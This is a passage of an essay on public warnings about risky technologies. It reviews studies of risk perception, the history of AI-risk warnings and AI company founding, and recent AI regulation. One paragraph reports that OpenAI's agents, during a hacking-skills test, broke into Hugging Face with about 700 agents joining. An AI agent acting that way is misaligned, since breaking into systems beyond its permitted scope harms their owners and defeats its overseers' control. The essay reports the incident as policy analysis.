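Smalley based his fears about public reactions to nanotechnology partly on 30 school essays. *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions* (Kahan, Braman and colleagues, 2008) had much better evidence, from an online survey of 1,862 American adults in December 2006. About 1,500 read only a short, neutral definition of nanotechnology. The other 350 or so also read a paragraph about its possible benefits, such as new treatments and cheaper energy, and another about its possible risks, such as harmful particles and invisible spying devices. Everyone then compared the risks with the benefits on a four-point scale, where 4 meant the benefits greatly outweighed the risks.

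The average score was 2.66 for those who read only the definition and 2.65 for those who also read about the risks and benefits. The information therefore did not frighten people overall, but it may have divided them. "Hierarchical individualists", who tend to respect authority and free markets, averaged 2.65 with the definition alone and 2.81 with the extra information. "Egalitarian communitarians", who tend to blame business for inequality, averaged 2.73 and 2.57 respectively. Kahan and colleagues attribute this to "cultural cognition", the tendency to believe that activities we admire are safe and activities we dislike are dangerous.

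These differences are small, about a sixth of a point in each direction. If the four cultural types were equally common, fewer than 90 people of each type read the extra information. The researchers also used one-tailed tests, which check only for a difference in the predicted direction and are easier to pass. Republicans and Democrats did not diverge significantly. Kahan and colleagues expected more division outside the laboratory, where people choose news that suits their politics. That is plausible, but their experiment could not test it. They published a version of the study in a scientific journal as *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2009).

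The survey also shows why it is risky to draw conclusions from people who already know about a technology. Among those who read only the definition, 81% of those already familiar with nanotechnology thought its benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 47% of the others. The familiar group was also less worried about guns, mad cow disease and the internet, which knowing about nanotechnology cannot explain. People who worry less about risk in general were probably more likely to read about nanotechnology in the first place, so the gap doesn't show that learning about it makes people like it.

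Two further experiments tested who should deliver a message and how. Kahan and Rejeski (2009), in *Toward a Comprehensive Strategy for Nanotechnology Risk Communication*, report that volunteers tended to agree with the fictional expert who seemed to share their values, whichever side that expert took. The volunteers' views converged when they saw experts like themselves on both sides. In the other experiment, describing how nanotechnology could remove arsenic from water or counter biological weapons made the technology seem more dangerous, probably because the fear of arsenic or weapons spread to it.

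Kahan and Rejeski warn that these artificial conditions do not lead directly to a practical strategy. Still, anyone preparing a public warning has good reason to seek supporters with different political views, because a warning from only one side may persuade only that side.

### Labels in Vermont

Vermont's labelling law provided a test outside the laboratory. From 1 July 2016, it required simple labels on genetically engineered food, such as "produced using genetic engineering". A common objection to such labels was that shoppers would read them as a warning that the food was unsafe.

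Kolodinsky and Lusk (2018), in *Mandatory labels can improve attitudes toward genetically engineered food*, used surveys of 7,871 people at five points between March 2014 and March 2017. They compared the change in Vermont with the change in the rest of the country, because a national trend would have affected both. They reported that the labels reduced opposition to genetically engineered food in Vermont by 19%. That figure is a percentage of the average score on a five-point scale, not the share of opponents who changed their minds.

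The 19% also depends on the choice of statistical model. It comes from one that gives Vermont its own trend over time. Opposition there had been rising before the labels appeared, so part of the labels' estimated effect seems to be the absence of a further rise. This model puts the fall in opposition at 0.59 points, while simpler models put it at about 0.28.

The average scores also suggest that the effect may not have lasted:

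| Survey | Vermont | Rest of the United States |
|---|---|---|
| March 2014 | 3.74 | 3.19 |
| March 2015 | 3.78 | 3.34 |
| March 2016 | 4.01 | 3.16 |
| November 2016, after labels | 3.47 | 3.36 |
| March 2017, after labels | 3.72 | 3.19 |

By March 2017, opposition in Vermont had almost returned to its level of three years earlier, possibly because a federal law overrode Vermont's law within a month, although many labels stayed on packages longer. The levels in the two columns are also hard to compare, because Vermonters said by telephone whether they supported or opposed modified food, while people elsewhere said online how concerned they were about its effects on health.

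Even if the benefit was temporary, the labels did not cause the alarm that opponents had predicted. But a label is a much milder message than a warning about a catastrophe, and Vermont held no referendum on labelling, so no referendum campaign tried to frighten or reassure Vermonters.

### Headlines about an AI catastrophe

Some critics of public warnings about AI worry about distraction more than panic. They argue that stories about AI wiping out humanity draw attention away from harms it already causes, such as biased decisions and fake pornography.

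*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments conducted in 2024 with 10,800 people in total, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. Some volunteers read five headlines and short introductions about threats to humanity's survival. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the same style so that only the content would differ.

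The headlines about humanity's survival raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Concern about immediate harms mostly stayed the same or rose slightly. The main exception was in the second experiment, where people who had read these headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correcting for the number of tests, and there was no such drop in the third and largest experiment. People also thought the immediate harms were more likely than a catastrophe, whichever headlines they had read.

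Reading about extinction therefore does not seem to make individuals forget about biased software. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people come to see AI as human, notes that this does not settle whether such stories influence what institutions fund and regulate. A minister with time for only one AI bill has to choose between problems, while a volunteer filling in a questionnaire does not.

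Reading five headlines is also a poor approximation of following the news for years. Outside an experiment, people hear warnings repeatedly, hear others dismiss them, and discuss them with friends. The effect could grow with repetition or wear off, and a single session cannot show which is more likely.

A longer message seems to have a larger effect, at least on people who choose to hear it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience of a talk and discussion at Harvard. The median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe, if AI development continued unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. People who knew less about the subject beforehand changed their minds more. But the audience was not typical, since its median estimate was already 50% before the event, and there was no comparison group.

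### From concern to regulation

People can be convinced that a danger exists and still not act on it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, while existential risk had the least in every demographic group. A warning about extinction may therefore be less likely than one about unemployment to start a mass campaign for a ban.

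In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (2025), Brodeur, Cook and Valenta gave 2,142 Americans information about AI and the environment. Positive messages reduced support for regulation and increased support for subsidising some uses of AI. A public warning about a profitable technology will have to compete with messages like these, since companies that expect to lose money from regulation have good reason to pay for them.

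Support for regulation is already high, but it varies with the wording of the question. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority*, a poll by an advocacy group, found between 59% and 78% support for oversight, depending on how the policy was described. It also found that 86% of likely voters wanted a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful systems. People tend to agree with statements that interviewers read to them, and few would object to an off switch if nobody mentioned its drawbacks.

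Academic surveys can have a similar limitation. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked respondents how far they agreed, on a seven-point scale, that AI "requires regulation". Someone who wants a label on fake videos and someone who wants to close every AI laboratory could both strongly agree. High support for regulation is therefore not evidence that people want a crude rule or that they would recognise a good one.

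### Whether AI divides people by party

Kahan's experiments suggest that warnings about AI could split people along political lines. But Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) note that AI has not yet become a strongly polarising issue in advanced democracies. They designed an experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy to investigate why.

In a July 2026 survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), Republicans, Democrats and independents were almost equally likely to see AI as at least somewhat risky for society. They disagree more about what to do. In a 2026 Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, reported in The Brighter Side of News' *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI*, 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI and only 8% said too much, but Democrats were much more likely than Republicans to want more regulation. An August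 2026 survey of 1,000 adults, described in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), found a similar divide over data centres.

| View | Democrats | Independents | Republicans | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is at least somewhat risky for society | 85% | 87% | 84% | University of Wisconsin–Madison |
| The most powerful AI needs an off switch | 88% | 86% | 83% | AI Policy Institute |
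| The government has done too little to regulate AI | 77% | 72% | 53% | The Brighter Side of News |
| Opposed to a data centre in their community | 76% | 67% | 52% | Talking Points Memo |

The partisan gap is widest on questions about what the government or a company should be allowed to do, which Americans disagreed about before anyone warned them about AI. Donald Trump loudly supported data centres during the 2026 campaign, so some Democrats may have been reacting to him. Even so, most Republicans wanted more regulation and opposed a data centre near their homes. These surveys cannot show whether a new warning would widen the gap.

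### Support and salience

A person can support a rule without caring much whether it passes. Salience is how much an issue matters to people when they vote, and politicians can safely ignore a popular proposal if its salience is low.

Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) found that 44% of registered voters called AI very important to their vote in that year's congressional elections. AI ranked eleventh of 16 issues, behind the economy at 84%. The share was 54% among supporters of Democratic candidates and 34% among supporters of Republican candidates.

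How important an issue appears in polls also depends on how the question is asked. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* reports an NBC exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. But voters can name many major factors. When CBS News (2026) asked people to choose their most important issue from a list, the economy came first and the state of democracy second.

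People can quickly turn an opinion into a rule when they have a specific decision to make, as recent votes on data centres show. According to FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026), voters approved 44 local measures restricting data centres, nearly half of them in Ohio. The only measure to fail would have required public hearings on large industrial projects in Harwood, a North Dakota town with fewer than a thousand residents. Some of the Ohio measures were bans. WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) reports that 80% of voters in the city of Trenton supported a ban on data centres above 25 megawatts.

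These votes give people reason to fear that the public will demand bans, but warnings about catastrophe seem to have played only a small part in them. WVXU found that Ohioans were mainly worried about electricity bills, noise, pollution, water and officials who kept projects secret. When researchers writing in Talking Points Memo asked people to explain their opposition in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% the cost of electricity and water. Another 13% expressed a general distrust of AI or the industry.

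The two kinds of concern are still related. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that voters who thought AI did more harm than good tended to oppose data centres in their communities. Campaigners may also try to combine the two concerns. In July and August 2026 the consultancy Engagious tested messages about AI risk on groups of conservatives and liberals. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends starting with problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, and ending with future catastrophes. A few focus groups are weak evidence that this works.

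If a public warning did lead to new rules, those rules might not reduce the risk. A town can avoid a data centre's noise by banning it, but a ban meant to prevent a catastrophe achieves very little if the company builds in the next county. Someone who warns the public about an AI catastrophe should therefore say which rule would reduce the risk, because people may otherwise support whatever measure they can vote on.

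High support may also fail to produce a law. Legislators have to agree on a text, companies can lobby against it, and courts can overturn it. The public debate about recombinant DNA led to more than a dozen bills in Congress, but none passed.

### How experts and legislators respond

We cannot infer from experiments on the public whether technologists would respond better to the same warning. AI experts are more optimistic about AI than the public is. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts in 2024, and found that 56% of the experts but only 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. The two groups largely agreed about regulation, however, with more than half of each worrying more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much. Opinions may have changed since then.

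*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts who knew least about safety research were also the least worried about catastrophe. If ignorance explains their lack of concern, a narrow warning could have a large effect. But this is a correlation, and Kahan's survey shows that such correlations can mislead. Experts who were already worried may have read more about safety.

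In *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* (2023), Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff describe an experiment in which they worked with a think tank to email thousands of American state legislators about AI policy. Some emails told a story and others provided expert information. Both attracted more interest than a plain message, and the stories worked about as well as the expert information. So a vivid account of a danger may get a legislator's attention as easily as careful evidence does, which should worry anyone who fears poorly targeted rules. But the experiment measured responses such as clicking on a link, which may not lead a legislator to write a bill.

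## Artificial intelligence: warnings to developers, then to the public

For about two decades, people who feared that artificial intelligence could destroy humanity mostly warned researchers, founders and donors. In 2023, many of them began warning the public. Nobody planned this sequence, but it lets us compare the two kinds of warning. The early warnings led to useful safety research and helped persuade several people to start AI companies. Since the public warnings began, some governments have passed modest laws about the most powerful systems, but none has stopped companies from developing them.

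### The audience before 2023

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American researcher, co-founded the institute now called MIRI in 2000. He originally wanted to build a superhuman AI, but soon decided that this would probably be disastrous unless somebody first worked out how to give it the right goals. MIRI wrote mainly for programmers and scientists, and raised much of its money from people who had become rich in technology. In 2018 it announced that it would keep most new research private by default, partly because the results might help people build dangerous systems sooner.

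A machine much more intelligent than people might wipe them out without malice while pursuing some unrelated goal, because most goals are easier to reach with resources that people are using. Sam Altman, now the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, made this argument in two blog posts that a forum user reproduced in *Sam Altman's 2015 Blog Posts Machine Intelligence*. He called such a machine "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity".

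He recommended Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which did more than any other work to make the argument respectable. The warning reached a wide audience, and The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) reported that the book had become a best-seller. Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, praised it on Twitter. In July 2017 he told American state governors that AI threatened civilisation and that they should regulate it before something went wrong. Doug Ducey, the governor of Arizona, was surprised and worried that Musk wanted rules before anyone knew what they were dealing with. No state passed a law about catastrophic risks from AI until 2025.

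The warning had reached the public several years before ChatGPT without causing panic or crude regulation. But few policymakers thought it was urgent, so nearly everyone who acted on it before 2023 was a technologist or a funder.

### DeepMind's first investors

DeepMind started in London in 2010. Its founders wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Alton writes in *The end is nigh* that Yudkowsky helped introduce them to their first funder. This was Peter Thiel, an investor who also gave money to Yudkowsky's institute.

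DeepMind's founders did not need a warning to become interested in AGI. Shane Legg had finished a doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence in 2008, and Demis Hassabis had worked on AI for computer games since the 1990s. But few investors took AGI seriously at the time, and those who did included people who worried about it. Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder persuaded by Yudkowsky's arguments, invested in DeepMind. So did Musk, who later said he had wanted to keep an eye on the technology.

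Investing in a dangerous project funds it, whether or not the investor's influence lasts. Worried investors can easily think that owning part of the project can make it safer, and ownership does sometimes give them influence. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, DeepMind's founders insisted on an ethics board.

### Why Altman and Musk founded OpenAI

In his 2015 posts, Altman asked every government to regulate superhuman AI. He suggested that companies regularly show regulators what their systems could do, and that governments require safeguards against accidents and pay for safety research. He wanted the rules to slow innovation as little as possible. The people he thanked for reading drafts included Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, and Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals.

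Within months Altman was planning to build such a machine himself. *OpenAI Email Archives from Musk v. Altman*, a collection of messages that came out mostly through a later lawsuit, includes an email he sent Musk on 25 May 2015 proposing a "Manhattan Project for AI". He had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". In that case, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". Merkle had given much the same reason for not keeping quiet about nanotechnology.

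A June email shows how the plan affected Altman's warning to policymakers. He and Musk had been discussing a letter about regulation, and Altman now suggested releasing it only after the laboratory was under way. Musk replied, "Agree on all". This is a small but clear example of a technologist delaying a public warning because he had started to build the thing he was warning about. In the same email, Altman proposed that five people, including himself, Musk and Bill Gates, should decide how to use the technology for the good of the world when the answer was not obvious. Cremer and Kemp's objection to small, unrepresentative groups applies well to this proposal.

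OpenAI began as a nonprofit in December 2015. According to Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024), Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman had planned to raise $100 million, but Musk wanted to announce $1 billion so they would not look hopeless beside Google and Facebook. DeepMind had reportedly planned large counteroffers to OpenAI's first recruits. In February 2016, Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and told Brockman to offer higher salaries. These men's fear of what a rival might build made them compete harder.

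Musk gave a similar account in court in April 2026. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) reports his testimony that OpenAI exists because Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, called him a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital life. According to Aaj News' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*, Musk said that he asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page said this would be fine as long as the AI survived.

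Musk had good reason to tell the story this way. He owned a competing AI company and was suing OpenAI and Microsoft for more than $150 billion, claiming that OpenAI had betrayed its charitable mission. OpenAI's lawyer told the jury that Musk had "sour grapes" after losing a struggle for control. The jury rejected his claims in May because he had sued too late, according to Michigan Public (2026). *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) also reports that the jury did not rule on the merits, so the trial did not settle what the founders' motives were. The emails are better evidence than the testimony because the founders wrote them years before the lawsuit, although the two sides had some choice over which ones to make public.

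In a February 2023 tweet, reproduced in Smoking Robot (2023), Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding and been "critical in the decision to start openai". Altman knows first-hand how that decision was made, but he was also teasing a man who accused him of endangering humanity, and it suited him to suggest that his critic was partly responsible. The 2015 emails are mostly about Google, and Altman praises Bostrom on his blog. Yudkowsky probably had a real influence, but partly through Bostrom, whose book draws on his work.

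### Whether the race needed a warning

Deep learning, the method behind nearly all modern AI, became valuable for reasons that had nothing to do with extinction. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students in Toronto entered a deep learning program in a contest to recognise objects in photographs. It failed on about 15% of the pictures, compared with 26% for the next best entry. Google, Microsoft, the Chinese company Baidu and DeepMind then bid for the three men's new company, and Google bought it for $44 million, more than a year before *Superintelligence* appeared. In 2017, Google researchers working on translation developed the transformer, the design on which ChatGPT depends.

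So large companies would have competed over AI without any warning, but OpenAI may have made them release it sooner. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues recount that in June 2022 a Google engineer declared the company's chatbot, LaMDA, sentient. Google had not made LaMDA widely available. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Google announced a public rival about ten weeks later. Without OpenAI, Google might have waited for months or even a few years. It probably would not have waited much longer, because several companies already knew how to build such a system.

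The warnings also kept producing new competitors. In 2021 Amodei and other former OpenAI employees who wanted more emphasis on safety founded Anthropic, and Tallinn led its first large round of investment. Musk started xAI in 2023. Unlike the optimists in the unilateralist's curse, these founders thought the technology was dangerous. They concluded that they should be among the people building it because they trusted themselves with it more than they trusted their rivals.

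By 2022 it was difficult to separate caution from ordinary competition. Willison (2026) quotes an email in which Altman told OpenAI's board that he wanted to release a small free model "before Stability or someone else does". Altman thought this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it harder for new projects to raise money. Fewer rivals would certainly help OpenAI, and might also make an AI race safer.

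Donors who worried about AI faced the same difficulty. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, mainly to gain a say in how it handled safety. A commenter on the forum thread *What did AI Safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs* asked whether the grant had sped up the race, a downside the commenter thought the original proposal had failed to mention. The grant's direct effect was probably small, since Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI two years later. But the grant also signaled a safety-minded funder's support for OpenAI, which needed to recruit researchers who were worried about AI.

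Altman's claim that Yudkowsky did more than anyone else to accelerate AGI is therefore an exaggeration, but the warnings did help create at least two leading companies. It is clearer that the warnings affected who joined the race than that they affected whether there was one. Without DeepMind and OpenAI, less cautious companies might have led the field, so even some people who regret the race do not regret all of its effects.

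### The safety research that followed

The same warnings led technologists to start working on safety. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute held a conference in Puerto Rico for AI researchers, without reporters, which made it close to a narrow warning despite its size. Afterwards Musk gave $10 million for safety research, which the institute used to fund 37 projects. *Superintelligence FAQ* mentions the donation alongside the computer scientist Stuart Russell's call for his field to make the risks a central concern. In 2016 Russell opened a research centre on the subject at Berkeley, and Amodei and others at Google, OpenAI and two universities published a list of practical problems for safety researchers to solve.

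Some of this research also made AI more useful. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Amodei and Legg, described a way to teach an AI a goal that is hard to write down. People choose the better attempt from each pair the AI produces. A second program learns to predict their choices, and the AI then practises until that program gives it high scores. The researchers wanted to make AI do what people intend, the central problem in Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's arguments.

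OpenAI later applied the method to language models. In 2022 it reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of an ordinary model more than 100 times its size. ChatGPT used the same method and would have been much less popular without it. The work made chatbots more polite and less likely to help criminals, but also profitable. Its useful and harmful effects were very hard to separate, as von Neumann had said of technology in general.

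Private warnings therefore led to both safety work and the development of dangerous AI, as people who argue for a narrow warning have to concede. Nobody has measured which effect was larger. Companies spend far more on making AI powerful than on making it safe, but this is weak evidence about the effect of the warnings, because most of the money came from people who hoped to sell the technology.

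### Public warnings from 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it, but no leading laboratory stopped. Elon Musk signed the letter and registered his AI company, xAI, in the same month.

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, who had just left Google so that he could speak freely, signed it, as did Altman, Amodei and Hassabis. Some of the technologists now warning the public had first heard the warning privately.

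In January 2024, MIRI shifted its focus to persuading policymakers and the public to stop the development of superhuman AI, because its leaders had concluded that research was very unlikely to make such AI safe in time. Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, made the case in a popular book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The organisation that had tried hardest to warn technologists had decided that warning them was not enough, although its leaders based this decision on their own very pessimistic forecast, which many AI researchers do not share.

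In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published another statement, asking for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public strongly supported it and scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely. The signatories included Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump. Kahan's experiments suggest that a politically mixed list like this should persuade more people than a list from one side.

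In 2026, warnings came increasingly from inside the companies. Employees published a letter in July. In September, Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed putting outside evaluators inside the laboratories, coordinating the pace of progress among companies, and cooperating internationally. He committed Anthropic to accepting the evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. The founders, who had once tried to get ahead of each other for the sake of safety, were now publicly asking for a way to slow down together. This is hard to arrange in private because each company must trust the others to comply.

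Warning governments could also lead them to join the race. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI first. Altman had used the same comparison in his email to Musk nine years earlier. Describing a technology as powerful enough to end humanity makes it sound like something no government could leave to a rival, though many Americans would have wanted to stay ahead of China even without hearing a warning about extinction.

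### The new rules

These are the main measures that governments have adopted or proposed for advanced AI, together with a Colorado law on a different problem that is useful for comparison:

| Measure | Main target | What it requires | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union's AI Act, rules on general-purpose models | Strictest for models trained with more than 10^25 calculations | Testing, reducing serious risks, reporting incidents | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
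| California's SB 53 | Strictest for companies with models above 10^26 calculations and revenue above $500 million | Publishing safety plans, reporting incidents, protecting whistleblowers | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers, much as in California | Similar, with incident reports within 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Colorado's AI Act of 2024 | AI used in decisions such as hiring and lending | Precautions against discrimination | Replaced in May 2026 before it took effect |
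| White House accord | Six technology companies | Internal controls, an outside auditor and oversight by the board | Voluntary, with deadlines from December 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | Developers of models above 10^26 calculations | National rules on transparency, audits and incident reports | Bill in Congress |

Illinois has also passed a law on advanced AI.

California's law requires companies to explain what they are doing and report what goes wrong. It is hard to call premature, because legislators can require a company to describe its safeguards without knowing which ones work. The information companies provide could also help legislators write a better law, which eases the Collingridge dilemma a little.

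SB 53's predecessor, SB 1047, was more ambitious. Co-sponsored by the Center for AI Safety's political arm, it would have required safety precautions and a means of shutting models down, and allowed the state to sue companies for serious harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 after heavy lobbying, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He then asked a group of experts for advice, and a year later he signed SB 53, which drew on their report. So in California a public campaign first produced a bill that may have been crude, and then, after a year's delay, a better-targeted law that lacked most of the bill's force.

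The number of calculations used to train a model is a crude measure of its danger. A small model designed for biology could be more dangerous than a huge one that translates novels. But the number is easy to measure in advance, and a threshold based on it spares almost every small company. The European Union has partly dealt with the problem by letting the Commission change the threshold and apply the strict rules to smaller models that seem dangerous. The Commission's powers are also much stronger than California's. It can demand information, test a model itself and, if necessary, restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. Officials could use these powers crudely, but they have had them only since August 2026, so there is little evidence of how they will use them.

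California's law may also miss some dangerous events. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. The law defines a reportable incident largely by deaths, injuries or a greatly increased risk of catastrophe, so a company might argue that it doesn't have to report a break-in that hurts nobody. A break-in like this is an important warning about what AI agents might do later, and a well-aimed law would cover it clearly.

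Colorado's law is the best example of a rule that may have come too early. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the state replaced it in May 2026 with a law based on notifying people, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department. According to EPIC, a privacy group, the new version removed many important safety and testing requirements. The original law may have been hard to apply, or companies may just have disliked it. Either way, legislators wrote it to prevent discrimination, so warnings of catastrophe are not much to blame for its timing.

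The European Union has similarly postponed its rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as sorting job applications, until at least December 2027, partly because the technical standards were not ready. It proposed those rules in 2021, before the public warnings. So far, the rules about AI's ordinary harms have needed more revision than the newer rules about catastrophe, probably because the newer rules cover very few companies and require less of them.

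### A national rule for the United States

In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to tell the government about their tests of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. Because an executive order doesn't need Congress, a president can easily correct it or abolish it.

Technology companies then asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI. In Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the trade group CCIA estimates that overriding state laws would be worth about $600 billion to the federal government through 2035, nearly all of it in extra tax revenue from faster use of AI. The estimate depends on the group's own assumptions. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump ordered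 the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court instead.

A bipartisan draft from June 2026 would have overridden some state AI laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group complained the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In July the draft's sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it covers. In November the Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, proposed letting states keep rules stricter than the federal ones.

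A ban on state laws can be premature too. Legislators who forbid a kind of rule must know that nobody will need it, which is as hard as knowing which rule to make. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, quotes Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, as saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI". CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, replied that small businesses might struggle with fifty different sets of rules and might withdraw from some states. This worry is reasonable for rules about chatbots and privacy, but it matters much less for rules that apply only to a handful of very large developers.

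### What moved the rules

California and New York adopted their laws in 2025, so the incidents of 2026 cannot have caused them. The European Union had started drafting rules for general-purpose AI in 2022, before ChatGPT was released, but public warnings probably strengthened them. In April 2023 a group of members of the European Parliament working on the law responded publicly to the letter calling for a pause. They thought parts of it were alarmist but shared some of its concerns, and promised rules for very powerful AI.

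Lobbying often weakened the results. France, Germany and Italy tried to replace binding European rules for these models with self-regulation, partly to protect their own companies. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act only after the legislature agreed to bring it closer to California's law and cut the maximum fines. In 2025 Marc Andreessen's investment firm and OpenAI's Greg Brockman helped launch a political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates opposed to strict regulation.

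But the industry has not always won. It lost the Senate vote of 2025, and in 2026 Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law despite CCIA's request for a veto. The trade group counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131, or about one in nine, became law. This suggests that nervous legislatures usually propose many more laws than they pass. But the bills cover every kind of AI problem, so the figure is not the chance that a warning about catastrophe leads to a law.

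Elections may now matter more than open letters. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that the Democrats won both houses of Congress and that their incoming committee leaders promise to investigate AI companies. Trahan made her proposal to protect stricter state laws 16 days after the election. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), legislators of both parties have shown interest in ideas ranging from compulsory off switches to a ban on superintelligence. One new member, William Lawrence of Michigan, campaigned against data centres and called for a pause in AI development. Voters objected to data centres mainly for local reasons, but the people they elected may also vote on catastrophic risks.

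A ban on superintelligence could well be premature, because nobody can yet say exactly which training run would produce it. It could also be crude, depending on how Congress defined the term. A narrow definition would leave ordinary AI alone but might be easy to avoid, while a broad one could block useful medical or scientific systems. Supporters can reply that a ban is useful only if it comes before superintelligence exists. None of these proposals is law, and Trump could veto them until January 2029.

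### The White House accord

In mid-September 2026, soon after Amodei's essay, Trump rejected guardrails on AI and said the only guardrail it needed was a strong and smart president. Two weeks later, he and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on "super intelligence". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) describes promises of internal controls, independent audits and oversight by company boards, and reports that the White House was considering whether to make them binding.

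CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that at a meeting on 3 December the companies agreed to hire an outside auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards by the end of January. They will also announce how they plan to stop their models from accessing computer systems "in unexpected ways". This wording closely matches what had gone wrong at Hugging Face, which suggests that the incidents influenced the accord more than any theory about extinction did. Amodei's essay may also have helped, since outside scrutiny was his first proposal.

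The accord can hardly be a crude control, because no company breaks the law by ignoring it, and a company that finds it inconvenient can interpret words like "minimum" loosely. The greater danger is that it will reassure people without making them safer and give Congress a reason to wait. It has some value because published deadlines let outsiders see who missed them, and publicity seems to have worked on software makers. But it is much harder for outsiders to check whether an auditor was strict than whether a patch works.

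A Republican president who was publicly hostile to regulation asked companies to take these risks seriously after technologists had spoken publicly and their systems had broken into other people's computers. The companies would have learned little from a private warning.

### Doom as advertising

Some critics think warnings of extinction help companies sell AI, because a product that could end the world must be very powerful, and investors may want to own part of it. *The AGI Mythology*, by the research group AI Now Institute, argues that companies constantly claim AGI is months or weeks away, and that this claim has become central to how they attract investment. Predictions of disaster and predictions of riches both depend on the belief that AGI is near, although this argument is not directly about warnings of disaster.

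OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 shows how caution can generate publicity. In February 2019 it announced a program that wrote plausible text, but held back the full version in case people used it to produce propaganda or spam. Newspapers around the world described it as too dangerous to release. OpenAI released the full version that November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. The delay may still have been sensible given what OpenAI knew at the time.

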